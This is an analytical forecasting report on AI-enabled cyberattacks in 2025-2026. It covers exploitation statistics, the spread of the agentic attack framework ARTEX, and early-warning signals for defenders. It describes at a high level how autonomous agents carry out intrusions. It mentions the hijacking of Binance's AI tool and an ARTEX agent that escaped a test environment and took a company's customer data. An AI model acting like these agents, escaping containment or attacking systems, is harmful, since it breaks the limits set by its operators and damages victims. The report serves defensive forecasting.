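| Zero-days | 7.5 | about 11 |
| N-days, by subtraction | about 3 | between 6 and 7 |

N-days roughly doubled, while zero-days rose by a little under half. Much of the rise in zero-days came in August. Without that month, the 2026 monthly average was between 9 and 10, only slightly above the 2025 level. Google's two statements are compatible because its explanation covers eight months and the jump happened in the last of them, but "no flood" describes January to July much better than August. Over the full eight months, zero-days account for about half of the increase in exploited flaws, which is more than Google's wording suggests.

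August's high count of zero-days was probably not just chance, though a few attackers using long chains of flaws could have produced it. If zero-days arrived independently at an average of 8 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 30,000 months. But attackers often use several flaws together, as they did against PaperCut. If zero-days always came in pairs, such a month would occur about once in 350 months, and the chance of at least one in the twenty months since January 2025 would be about 6%.

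Counts from earlier years also make the 2026 figures look less extreme. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 132, a clear record but only about a third more than in 2023.

Google suggests one possible explanation for the rise in exploited n-days: attackers may find it easier to have AI analyze patches and published exploit code than to look for new zero-days. A simpler explanation is that attackers had more flaws to choose from. The number of CVEs published per month in 2026 was nearly double the 2025 average, and exploited n-days grew about as fast, as would happen if attackers kept exploiting the same small share of published flaws.

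AI may also have increased the supply of flaws that attackers want. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that disclosures of flaws Google rated high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this difference is largely because researchers point their AI agents at important systems.

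Defenders' discoveries can help attackers. In February 2026, the public learned of a flaw that a security firm's AI agent had found in BeyondTrust's software, which gives staff remote access to computers. Within four days, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw, and within seven days there were five more.

### Why other counts disagree

VulnCheck found a much smaller increase than Google did. In the first half of 2026, 10% more flaws had new evidence of exploitation than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) concludes that AI's effect has been "real but modest." Of 1,061 flaws researchers had found with AI, attackers were known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws.

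VulnCheck and Google studied different periods and counted different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's data stop in June, before the surge in zero-days and before GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that is good at writing exploits, became available. VulnCheck includes old flaws if the first evidence of exploitation is new, while Google appears to count only flaws that became public in the same period. A third of VulnCheck's total came from software for running websites, especially WordPress add-ons.

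For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 and put the number on the US government's official list at 82. A forecaster who asks whether attackers will exploit 300 flaws in six months therefore has to specify which count to use, since only VulnCheck's exceeds 300 for this period.

These numbers all count the flaws that attackers use, not the attacks. A flaw that a spy agency uses once, against one ministry, counts the same as one that criminals use against hundreds of companies. If attackers used each flaw on twice as many victims, the totals would not change.

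Counts of published exploit code are even less reliable. According to VulnCheck (2026), researchers and others produced more than 14,400 exploits in 2025 for that year's CVEs. Coverage was 16.5% higher than the year before, but much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. Markovic reports that defenders now face many of these non-working exploits. They waste defenders' time and make attackers look more productive than they are.

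### Measuring the time to exploit

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, 2026) and −7 days in 2025. The negative number means attackers routinely started before a patch existed (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). VulnCheck's figure was much higher, though it also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

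| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: average time from patch to exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck: median time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck: share exploited by the day of CVE publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) |
| Mandiant: median time from break-in to hand-off to another group | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds (2025) |

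A hypothetical example shows how the first two measures can differ so much. Suppose attackers first exploit two flaws 60 and 20 days before the patch, and three others 5, 10 and 30 days after it. The average time from patch to first exploitation is −7 days, even though attackers exploited three of the five flaws only after the patch. The second measure also includes old flaws. If the same attackers first exploit four of these 200, 400, 700 and 900 days after the patch, the median for all nine flaws is 30 days.

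Mannered averages aside, Mandiant's average can also hide the change that Google described. For example, if attackers exploit 8 zero-days two weeks before the patch and 3 n-days 12 days after it in one month, the average is about −7 days. If, a year later, they exploit 11 zero-days with the same lead and 7 n-days only 4 days after the patch, the average is still −7, although they are using more than twice as many n-days and exploiting them three times as fast. A forecaster should therefore track the speed of n-day exploitation separately.

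VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a rough measure of how soon attackers exploit flaws after disclosure. Attackers first exploited 80 of the 884 flaws counted in 2025 (9%) between 1 and 31 days after the CVE was published. In the first half of 2026, they exploited 75 of 495 (15%) in that window. That is almost as many in six months as in all of 2025, which fits Google's account of faster n-day attacks. But the total number exploited by the end of the first month, including those attacked on or before the day of publication, was about 200, which VulnCheck considers steady compared with 2024 and 2025.

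The fall in the median age of exploited flaws from 120 to 80 days is weaker evidence that attackers are working faster. When twice as many new flaws appear, they make up a larger share of what attackers can choose from, which lowers the median even if nobody works faster.

The CVE publication date is also an imperfect starting point. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity says a single date oversimplifies the reality. If a vendor announced a flaw in January, attackers used it in March and the CVE appeared in April, the data would show an attack before publication, even though defenders had two months' notice.

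Early in 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication had risen from 23.6% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, which seemed to show that attackers were speeding up. Six months later, the share was back at 23.4%, so a forecast that extended the rise would have gotten the direction wrong.

The fall in hand-off time from eight hours to 22 seconds is the most dramatic change in the table, but it has little to do with AI. Some criminals break into networks and pass the access to other groups, such as ransomware gangs. They used to sell it on underground forums, which took time, but now they often install the other group's malware during the break-in. The faster hand-off therefore doesn't show that attackers have automated their work with AI. Hand-offs also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025.

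### What the money shows

Using financial data doesn't require deciding which attacks used AI. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that ransomware gangs received about $820 million in 2025, roughly 8% less than in 2024. The number of victims the gangs claimed rose by about half over the same period.

If both figures are right, gangs earned much less per claimed victim. More victims may have refused to pay, gangs may have moved to smaller companies with less money, or they may have exaggerated their victim lists. The pattern is consistent with AI making attempts cheaper, since lower costs let criminals profit from victims who pay less. But ordinary competition among gangs could have produced much the same pattern by pushing them toward smaller targets.

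Payments are also a poor measure of damage. If a company refuses to pay and spends months rebuilding its systems, its losses don't appear in payment totals. This omission matters more as ransomware groups go after backups, which Mandiant saw them do widely in 2025. Insurance claims include some rebuilding costs, but only for insured companies, and they rise when more companies buy policies. Losses reported to the police depend on victims coming forward. Most figures for the whole of 2026 will come out in 2027, too late to help a forecaster judge the events of August.

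A few thefts account for most of the total losses. CSIS cites a figure of about $2.02 billion for the cryptocurrency North Korea took in 2025 and connects it to a scheme in which North Koreans used AI to get remote jobs under false names. But the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion that February in a hack the FBI attributed to North Korea. The $2.02 billion probably includes that theft. If so, most of the total came from one hack, and it is weak evidence of how much AI added to the job scheme.

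In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, three times what North Korea stole in all of 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor for the theft (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Binance's investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

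The AI tool used in the theft belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that stronger models have made attackers more capable, and better evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to valuable systems. A capability trend would not have predicted these weaknesses, because they depend on which tools the victim has installed and what those tools are allowed to do.

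Even so, the Binance theft will dominate any chart of 2026 losses. Labeling it "AI-enabled" and fitting a trend to the yearly totals will show an enormous increase in harm from AI, almost all of it from this one incident.

### What counts as an AI-enabled attack?

CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025, but adds that most of them used existing methods. The label "AI-enabled" has no fixed meaning and can cover a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct a phishing email, the espionage group whose AI agent did most of the hacking, and the Binance thieves who took over their victim's tool.

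A figure like this can rise without any increase in total attacks. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and groups known to use AI are responsible for 20% of them in the first year and 38% in the second. Attacks by these groups have risen by 90%, from 200 to 380. As AI use becomes routine among criminals, almost every attack will count as AI-enabled, and the label will no longer distinguish some attacks from others.

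Investigators also attribute attacks to AI unevenly. They recognize clumsy use, such as the invented severity rating in the zero-day exploit from May, more easily than skilled use. They have also become more interested in whether attackers use AI, so they will find it in attacks that would have passed without comment in 2024. Both problems affect counts of AI-enabled attacks far more than counts of exploited flaws.

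The mix of cases a company investigates can also change its figures. In Mandiant's investigations, the median time that intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes much of the rise to espionage and North Korean job fraud, where the median was 122 days. With fewer of those cases, the overall median might have fallen even if nobody had become better at detecting intruders.

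### More attacks, faster attacks or a changed balance?

There is good evidence that attackers are exploiting more flaws. Google's monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds from 2025 to 2026, and VulnCheck also found an increase, using different methods and an earlier cutoff. It is less certain whether the number of attacks or victims rose, because both companies count flaws.

The evidence for faster attacks is strongest for n-days. The BeyondTrust and PaperCut attacks both began within four days of disclosure, and VulnCheck's data show more flaws being exploited within a month of publication. AI probably contributed in 2026, since researchers had shown that models could do this work and Google had found attackers using them for it. AI played a smaller role in 2025. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI,"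 and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organizational failures.

A change in the offense-defense balance is harder to establish, because the balance also depends on what defenders spend and how quickly they act. Defenders improved in some ways in 2025. Organizations in Mandiant's investigations were the first to notice the intrusion 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024. But *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), published by Tenable, which sells vulnerability management tools, reports that organizations were taking longer to patch flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance calling for organizations to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days. Even an organization that met that deadline would have had only a day to spare in the PaperCut and BeyondTrust cases.

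Faster attacks and slower patching both favor offense, so the balance has probably shifted against organizations that take weeks to update internet-facing software. This is an inference from timing. Nobody has published comparable figures for what attackers spend on these targets and what defenders spend to protect them, and the drop in ransomware income in 2025 is, if anything, evidence against such a shift. For organizations that patch within a day or two, the n-day evidence gives little reason to think the balance has changed, although a lasting rise in zero-days like the one in August would put them at greater risk too.

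## Which signals came before the changes?

In autumn 2026, the clearest early sign of trouble was the spread of a free hacking tool called ARTEX, which attackers mostly ran on cheap models. Forecasters had a longer warning from the capability trend, but they couldn't get a date from it. They could use newly published patches to identify software that attackers might target next, but often only days ahead.

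To compare signals like these, a forecaster needs to know how long before the change each one appeared, how often nothing followed it, and how often attackers changed without it. False alarms are the hardest to count, because people write histories of the tools that did damage and forget the others.

### ARTEX from July to December

ARTEX is an agentic attack framework. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the operator gives it a target and a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the attack with little further input. Its developer, who used the name Autumn-27, intended it for authorized security testing.

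| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 26 | Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX on GitHub |
| August | Attackers start using it |
| Late September | An attacker begins breaching South Korean financial institutions |
| October 7 | CrowdStrike reports those breaches |
| October 8 | Autumn-27 withdraws the code, after users have made more than 12,000 copies |
| November 13 | The FBI issues an alert |
| December 5 | The FBI extends its warning to AI attack frameworks in general |

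The July publication date for ARTEX comes from *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026). Cisco Talos also gives July, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August.

The tool was public for about two months before the attacks that made it famous, and for 73 days before CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The FBI issued its alert on day 110. By then the attacker in South Korea had taken personal information on about 67,000 people, according to the text of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Zorz describes two other large campaigns. In one, a Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX in compromising ConnectWise's backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations'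 accounts. In the other, an espionage group used it against more than 200 organizations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key points.

Outsiders could also count ARTEX's web consoles. Each operator runs one to control the agents, and many left theirs visible to the whole internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 such consoles between June 1 and November 24, only 831 of which appeared before the developer withdrew the code.

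Fewer than 10 new consoles a week appeared in August, which leaves at least about 770 for the five weeks between the end of August and the withdrawal, or roughly 145 a week. The rate was therefore already more than ten times August's before the withdrawal. Afterward it rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

The withdrawal did not stop the spread, but it may not have caused the surge either. The number was already climbing, and CrowdStrike had made the tool famous the day before. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal and had more than 6,900 copies of its own by late November.

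The count has serious flaws as a measure of attackers. It misses consoles behind firewalls, counts a console twice if it moves to a new address, and includes many that belong to security researchers and companies testing their own defenses. Even if half of those that appeared after October 8 were duplicates or harmless, the other half would be more than four times the total from before. Other counts are lower. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, found 1,465 exposed consoles on November 5, while The Hacker News gives about 4,200 for the last week of the data. The methods differ, so a forecaster should not calculate a growth rate from these two numbers.

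Incidents also rose. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that companies disclosed twenty related incidents in about three weeks, after nine that the security company Wiz, where both authors work, had linked in October. Requests for Wiz's incident responders tripled. Wiz sells protection against these attacks, and companies may have become more willing to mention AI, but that willingness alone is hard to accept as the reason requests for help tripled.

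Some incidents had no attacker behind them. For example, the software company WorkOS lost customer data to a researcher's ARTEX agent that had escaped from a test environment. Other disruptions may have had nothing to do with ARTEX. The FBI issued its alert during a run of outages at Microsoft, the US aviation authority and several banks, but officials had not linked any of them to ARTEX (Stanton, 2026, *What is ARTEX?*).

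### The model or the packaging?

If a new model determined when these attacks took off, they should have increased after its release regardless of the software people ran it in, whereas if the packaging determined the timing, the increase should have come after ARTEX's publication regardless of which model was current.

The attacker in South Korea mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with some help from GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the espionage group also used a DeepSeek model, along with another company's. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1 Flash on September 10, two or three weeks before the South Korean breaches began, and GLM-5.3 was about a month old. These dates alone make the model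 look decisive.

But attackers were using ARTEX in August, before V4.1 Flash existed. No public record shows which models they ran. They could have used V4.1 Flash's predecessor, V4 Flash, which was cheap and popular. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) lists two versions of V4 Flash, labeled 0423 and 0731, among the three most-used models that August on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many models. So V4.1 Flash can't have been necessary for the first attacks, though it may have helped them spread.

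The timing can't separate the two explanations any further, partly because DeepSeek retired V4 Flash when it released V4.1 Flash and sent requests for the old model to the new one. An attacker who had set up ARTEX in August through DeepSeek's own service would have had a better model in September without changing anything.

Comparing ARTEX with rival tools is a better test of the model's effect. PentAGI, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI are all older than ARTEX, and their users also had access to cheap models, yet The Hacker News reports that ARTEX was the most widely deployed framework by a wide margin. A capable, cheap model was evidently not enough to make every such tool popular. Something about ARTEX mattered, perhaps its ease of use, its Chinese-language interface or its publicity. If counts for the older frameworks also jumped in mid-September, that would be a good reason to attribute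 more of ARTEX's growth to the model.

The speed of the spread also suggests that it came more from adoption than from growth in capability. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week at the end of August to around 1,000 a week in mid-October, a hundredfold increase in about six weeks. A time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by about 23% in that time.

The model was still a precondition. Greig reports that the FBI found DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the attacker-controlled systems it analyzed, and attributed this to their capability, low price and lack of refusals. Some of that popularity is ordinary, because a widely used model will also turn up often among criminals. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reports that V4.1 Flash handled 41 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens in OpenRouter's worldwide ranking in the second week of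 October, or 24%.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pricing suits this kind of work unusually well because an agent rereads its own history before every step. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) lists an off-peak price of $0.003 per million tokens for text the system has recently processed, compared with $0.15 for new text. An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps processes 50 million tokens, which cost 15 cents at the lower rate and $7.50 at the higher one.

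The most likely explanation is that cheap models had become good enough by summer, and that the tools built around them determined when large numbers of people started using them for attacks. A forecaster who waited for a headline release would have had little reason to react in August or September. One who followed open-weight models would have done better, since anyone can download V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, but would still have had to guess what people would build with them.

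### Earlier tools that got loose

Attackers have often changed what they do after a working tool became public, with delays ranging from a week to several years.

| Tool | Became available | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder | September 2022 | A rival gang used it | About a week |
| Mirai source code | September 30, 2016 | Attack on the internet company Dyn | 21 days |
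| EternalBlue exploit | April 14, 2017 | WannaCry outbreak | 28 days |
| ARTEX | July 26, 2026 | Breaches of South Korean financial institutions | About two months |
| Babuk ransomware source code | September 2021 | Ten ransomware families using it by mid-2023 | Up to 21 months |
| Cobalt Strike | 2012 | Sharp rise in malicious use in 2020 | About eight years |

EternalBlue is a Windows exploit developed by the US National Security Agency. Four weeks after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put it online, the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before the outbreak. Internet scans gave forecasters another clue before the outbreak. By late April, the scans were finding tens of thousands of computers with a backdoor from the same leak. Like the ARTEX consoles, those infections showed that people had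 moved from downloading the tools to using them.

Mirai is malware that takes over cameras, routers and other household devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic. Its creators had already knocked the journalist Brian Krebs's site offline by the time one of them published the code, so the publication came too late to serve as a warning of the first large attacks. It did come before other operators began using Mirai. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a 2017 study by Manos Antonakakis and colleagues, found that infections peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November, two months after the code came out.

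Leaked ransomware builders let people with no programming skill make their own versions of the ransomware. In August 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported 396 distinct LockBit samples in its data, 312 of which came from leaked builders. The leaks' effect on the number of victims is less clear, because some of the criminals who used the builders would have used other ransomware instead.

Metasploit, released in 2003, and Cobalt Strike were built for professional security testers and later adopted by criminals and spies. The security company Proofpoint found that malicious use of Cobalt Strike rose by 161% between 2019 and 2020, eight years after its launch. Part of that delay was probably because Cobalt Strike is a paid product, so attackers needed stolen or cracked copies. ARTEX was free, and its users needed much less expertise. Zorz sees it on the same path as the two older tools,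 "only much faster."

ARTEX and EternalBlue each became public on a particular day, so watching for such tools meant following events, much like watching for headline AI model releases. But forecasters could learn little from publication alone about how many people would use a tool. For that, they needed a trend, such as the weekly number of new consoles or infected machines. Combining events and trends worked best in these cases.

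### Tools that few attackers picked up

That table lists only tools that attackers took up, which makes publication look like a better signal than it is. One counterexample is AutoSploit, a free program that its developer published in January 2018. It found vulnerable machines online and attacked them automatically with Metasploit's exploits. Security experts feared it would let anyone attack at scale, much as people later said of ARTEX, but no well-documented major campaign followed.

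In September 2025 the security company Check Point gave a similar warning about HexStrike AI, reporting that criminals were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws. More than a year later, McCarthy and Ramati list it among the frameworks that attackers use, but ARTEX is far more common. Cisco Talos found more than 700 PentAGI systems reachable online, many of which may belong to legitimate testers. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a 16-day intrusion that used that framework and involved four cloud accounts. These tools did some harm, but predicting a wave of attacks each time one was published would usually have been wrong.

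Usage counts can reduce the false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one in six published attack tools becomes popular with criminals. New installations rise tenfold within a month for 90% of those tools and, because researchers try out whatever is in the news, for 15% of the others. A tenfold rise is then six times as likely for a tool that becomes popular with criminals, so it raises the odds from 1:5 to 6:5, a probability of about 55%.

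Such a rule would probably have flagged ARTEX in September, before CrowdStrike's report, but that is easier to say in hindsight. Researchers worked out the weekly counts afterward from stored internet scans, and in August nobody had a particular reason to look for this tool among the thousands on GitHub. A forecaster could avoid this problem by following every public agentic framework from the day it appears, since only a handful have been widely discussed so far.

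### Patches and published exploits

Disclosure of a flaw gives much shorter notice but identifies the target. In the BeyondTrust case of February 2026, Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. Customers who patched on day three were ahead of all six groups, and those who patched on day five were ahead of five. Customers who waited two weeks had been exposed to all six, and possibly to others that Google could not see.

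Published exploit code can shorten the warning time further. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in August that China-linked groups had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration exploit. Those were the fastest cases, and some of the groups may have had their own exploits ready.

*Before We Knew It* (Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, 2012), the classic study of attack volume, searched records from 11 million computers for zero-day attacks. It identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for about ten months on average. A few careful attackers had been using each flaw against chosen targets. After disclosure, many others joined in, and the number of attacks rose between twofold and 100,000-fold. The study shows that widespread attacks usually begin after disclosure, but not that keeping flaws secret would make people safer, because disclosure also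 brings the patch.

Attackers are known to exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, Jay Jacobs and colleagues examined about 76,000 flaws from 2009 to 2018. Attackers were known to have exploited about 4,200 of them, or 5.5%. Published exploit code existed for about 9,700 flaws, but for only about half of those known to have been exploited.

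| | Flaws | Known to be exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploit code | 9,700 | about 2,100 | 22% |
| No public exploit code | 66,300 | about 2,100 | 3% |

Public exploit code made exploitation about seven times as likely, which is a strong signal. But a forecaster who predicted attacks on every flaw with public exploit code would have been wrong almost four times in five and missed half of the flaws that attackers used. AI has probably made the signal noisier, since much of the exploit code it produces doesn't work.

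BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in May 2019, shows that even a well-supported warning may not come true. A worm like WannaCry could have used the flaw to spread, and the US National Security Agency took the unusual step of urging people to patch. Metasploit added an exploit for it that September. The attacks that came in November only installed cryptocurrency-mining software, crashed many of the machines they hit, and did not spread by themselves. Urgent patching may have helped prevent a worm, so the warning was not necessarily unreasonable.

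The number of disclosures is more useful for forecasting total attacks than any single disclosure. In 2026 exploited flaws rose along with disclosures in both VulnCheck's and Google's counts, but VulnCheck found a much smaller rise. A forecaster could reasonably expect more disclosures to be followed by more exploitation, but how much more is hard to predict. Neither patches nor public code gives any warning of a zero-day.

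### Releases, trends, markets and bans

The remaining signals are slower or harder to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview came out six months before the October wave, so its announcement was a kind of early warning. But a forecaster who had reacted as strongly to GPT-2, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 would have predicted several surges that didn't come when expected. Benchmark trends correctly implied that models would become able to carry out longer attacks, but forecasters could not have used them to predict that the change would come in October rather than the following spring.

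Open-weight models catching up is a more direct signal because it concerns what attackers can get. Based on the usual lag of four to seven months, these models were expected to match Mythos Preview between August and November, and the ARTEX wave fell in that period. But that match makes the method look more reliable than it is, because the attackers' main model was popular largely for its price, and many attackers used hosted models. According to Greig, Amazon found groups stealing other people's access keys to AI services and using those services to search for more keys. A count of downloadable models would miss this source of access.

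Criminal advertisements are cheap to post and often fraudulent, but the Shadow Brokers' offer deserved more attention than it got. They tried to auction their stolen tools in August 2016, nine months before WannaCry, and attracted hardly any bids. ARTEX spread without a criminal seller, and a paid version, ARTEX PRO, is now available too. In May, Koch forecast that criminal services would sell packaged AI attacks 18 to 36 months later. That looks too slow, because a free tool gave people with little expertise much of the same help within three months, although buying a full service with support would be easier still.

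Account bans gave the longest useful warning of how attackers would work. Anthropic's reports of August and November 2025 described agents doing most of the work in an intrusion, about a year before such attacks became common. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) notes that by September 2026 Google was also reporting that the more advanced attackers were starting to move from asking models questions to letting agents act. But when attackers moved to DeepSeek's models, forecasters could learn less about them from Anthropic's bans.

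| Signal | Lead time | Hits | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline release | None to several years | Stable Diffusion; arguably Mythos Preview | GPT-2, LLaMA and R1 in their first year | Voice-clone fraud |
| Benchmark trend | Months to years | Ability to complete longer attacks | Hard to score without dates | The timing of the 2026 wave |
| Open-weight catch-up | Weeks to months | GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash | R1 | The 2025 campaigns with Claude |
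| Patch or exploit code | Hours to two months | BeyondTrust; WannaCry | BlueKeep; most published exploits | Zero-days |
| Packaged tool | A week to years | ARTEX; LockBit builder | AutoSploit | Groups that build their own tools |
| Criminal market offer | Up to nine months | The Shadow Brokers' auction | Many WormGPT imitations | ARTEX's free release |
| Account bans | About a year | Agent-run intrusions | Possibly the rise in risk scores | Attackers on other companies' models |

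### Do the signals come too late?

Defenders might object that a tool's publication or a rise in its use doesn't help them because the attacks have already begun. Intrusions happen so quickly that it is too late to start preparing once an agent is inside the network. Microsoft saw an agent go from searching for leaked passwords to stealing data in five minutes, and the FBI knows of intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours.

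But most victims are not among the first to be attacked. About 90% of the counted ARTEX consoles appeared after CrowdStrike's report, and five of the six groups in the BeyondTrust case arrived after the first had been seen. WannaCry's victims had almost two months to install the patch before the attack. Suppose a company needs three weeks to replace leaked passwords, take internal tools off the public internet and speed up its patching. If it had started on October 7, it would have finished on October 28, when about half of the consoles counted by late November had yet to appear. If it had waited for the FBI alert, it would have finished on December 4. Console numbers are only a rough guide to attacks, but a five-week delay would matter under almost any assumption.

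Lists of ARTEX's known addresses go out of date quickly because its agents change addresses within minutes and its users keep modifying the code. The FBI's later notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), calls ARTEX "one example of a broader shift," so if the company responds to the warning with general precautions, they have a better chance of still working against the next framework.

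The objection does hold for work that can take years, such as replacing an old payment system or training a security team. Counting consoles won't give that much notice. For those decisions, the capability trend is the only signal in the table that changes early enough, though it can't be used to predict when attackers will act.

### A table to maintain

A forecaster can follow these signals in a few hours a month. The thresholds below are judgments, since there are too few past cases to calculate them. Recording the date of each alarm and what happened in the following six months helps the forecaster count false alarms as well.

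| What to record | How often | Latest value | What should raise the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exposed consoles for each public attack framework | Weekly | ARTEX: 900 to 1,300 | A tenfold rise for any framework within a month |
| Groups exploiting a serious new flaw | For each flaw | BeyondTrust: one by day 4, six by day 7 | Several groups by day 2, repeatedly |
| Open-weight lag on cyber tests | At each major release | Four to seven months | A lag of two months or less |
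| Price of the models attackers favor | Monthly | V4.1 Flash: $0.15 per million new input tokens, off-peak | A much stronger model at the same price |
| Work that banned users give to AI | At each company report | Agents active inside victims' networks | A further stage done without a person |
| Paid attack tools | Monthly | ARTEX PRO on sale | Evidence of customers and victims |
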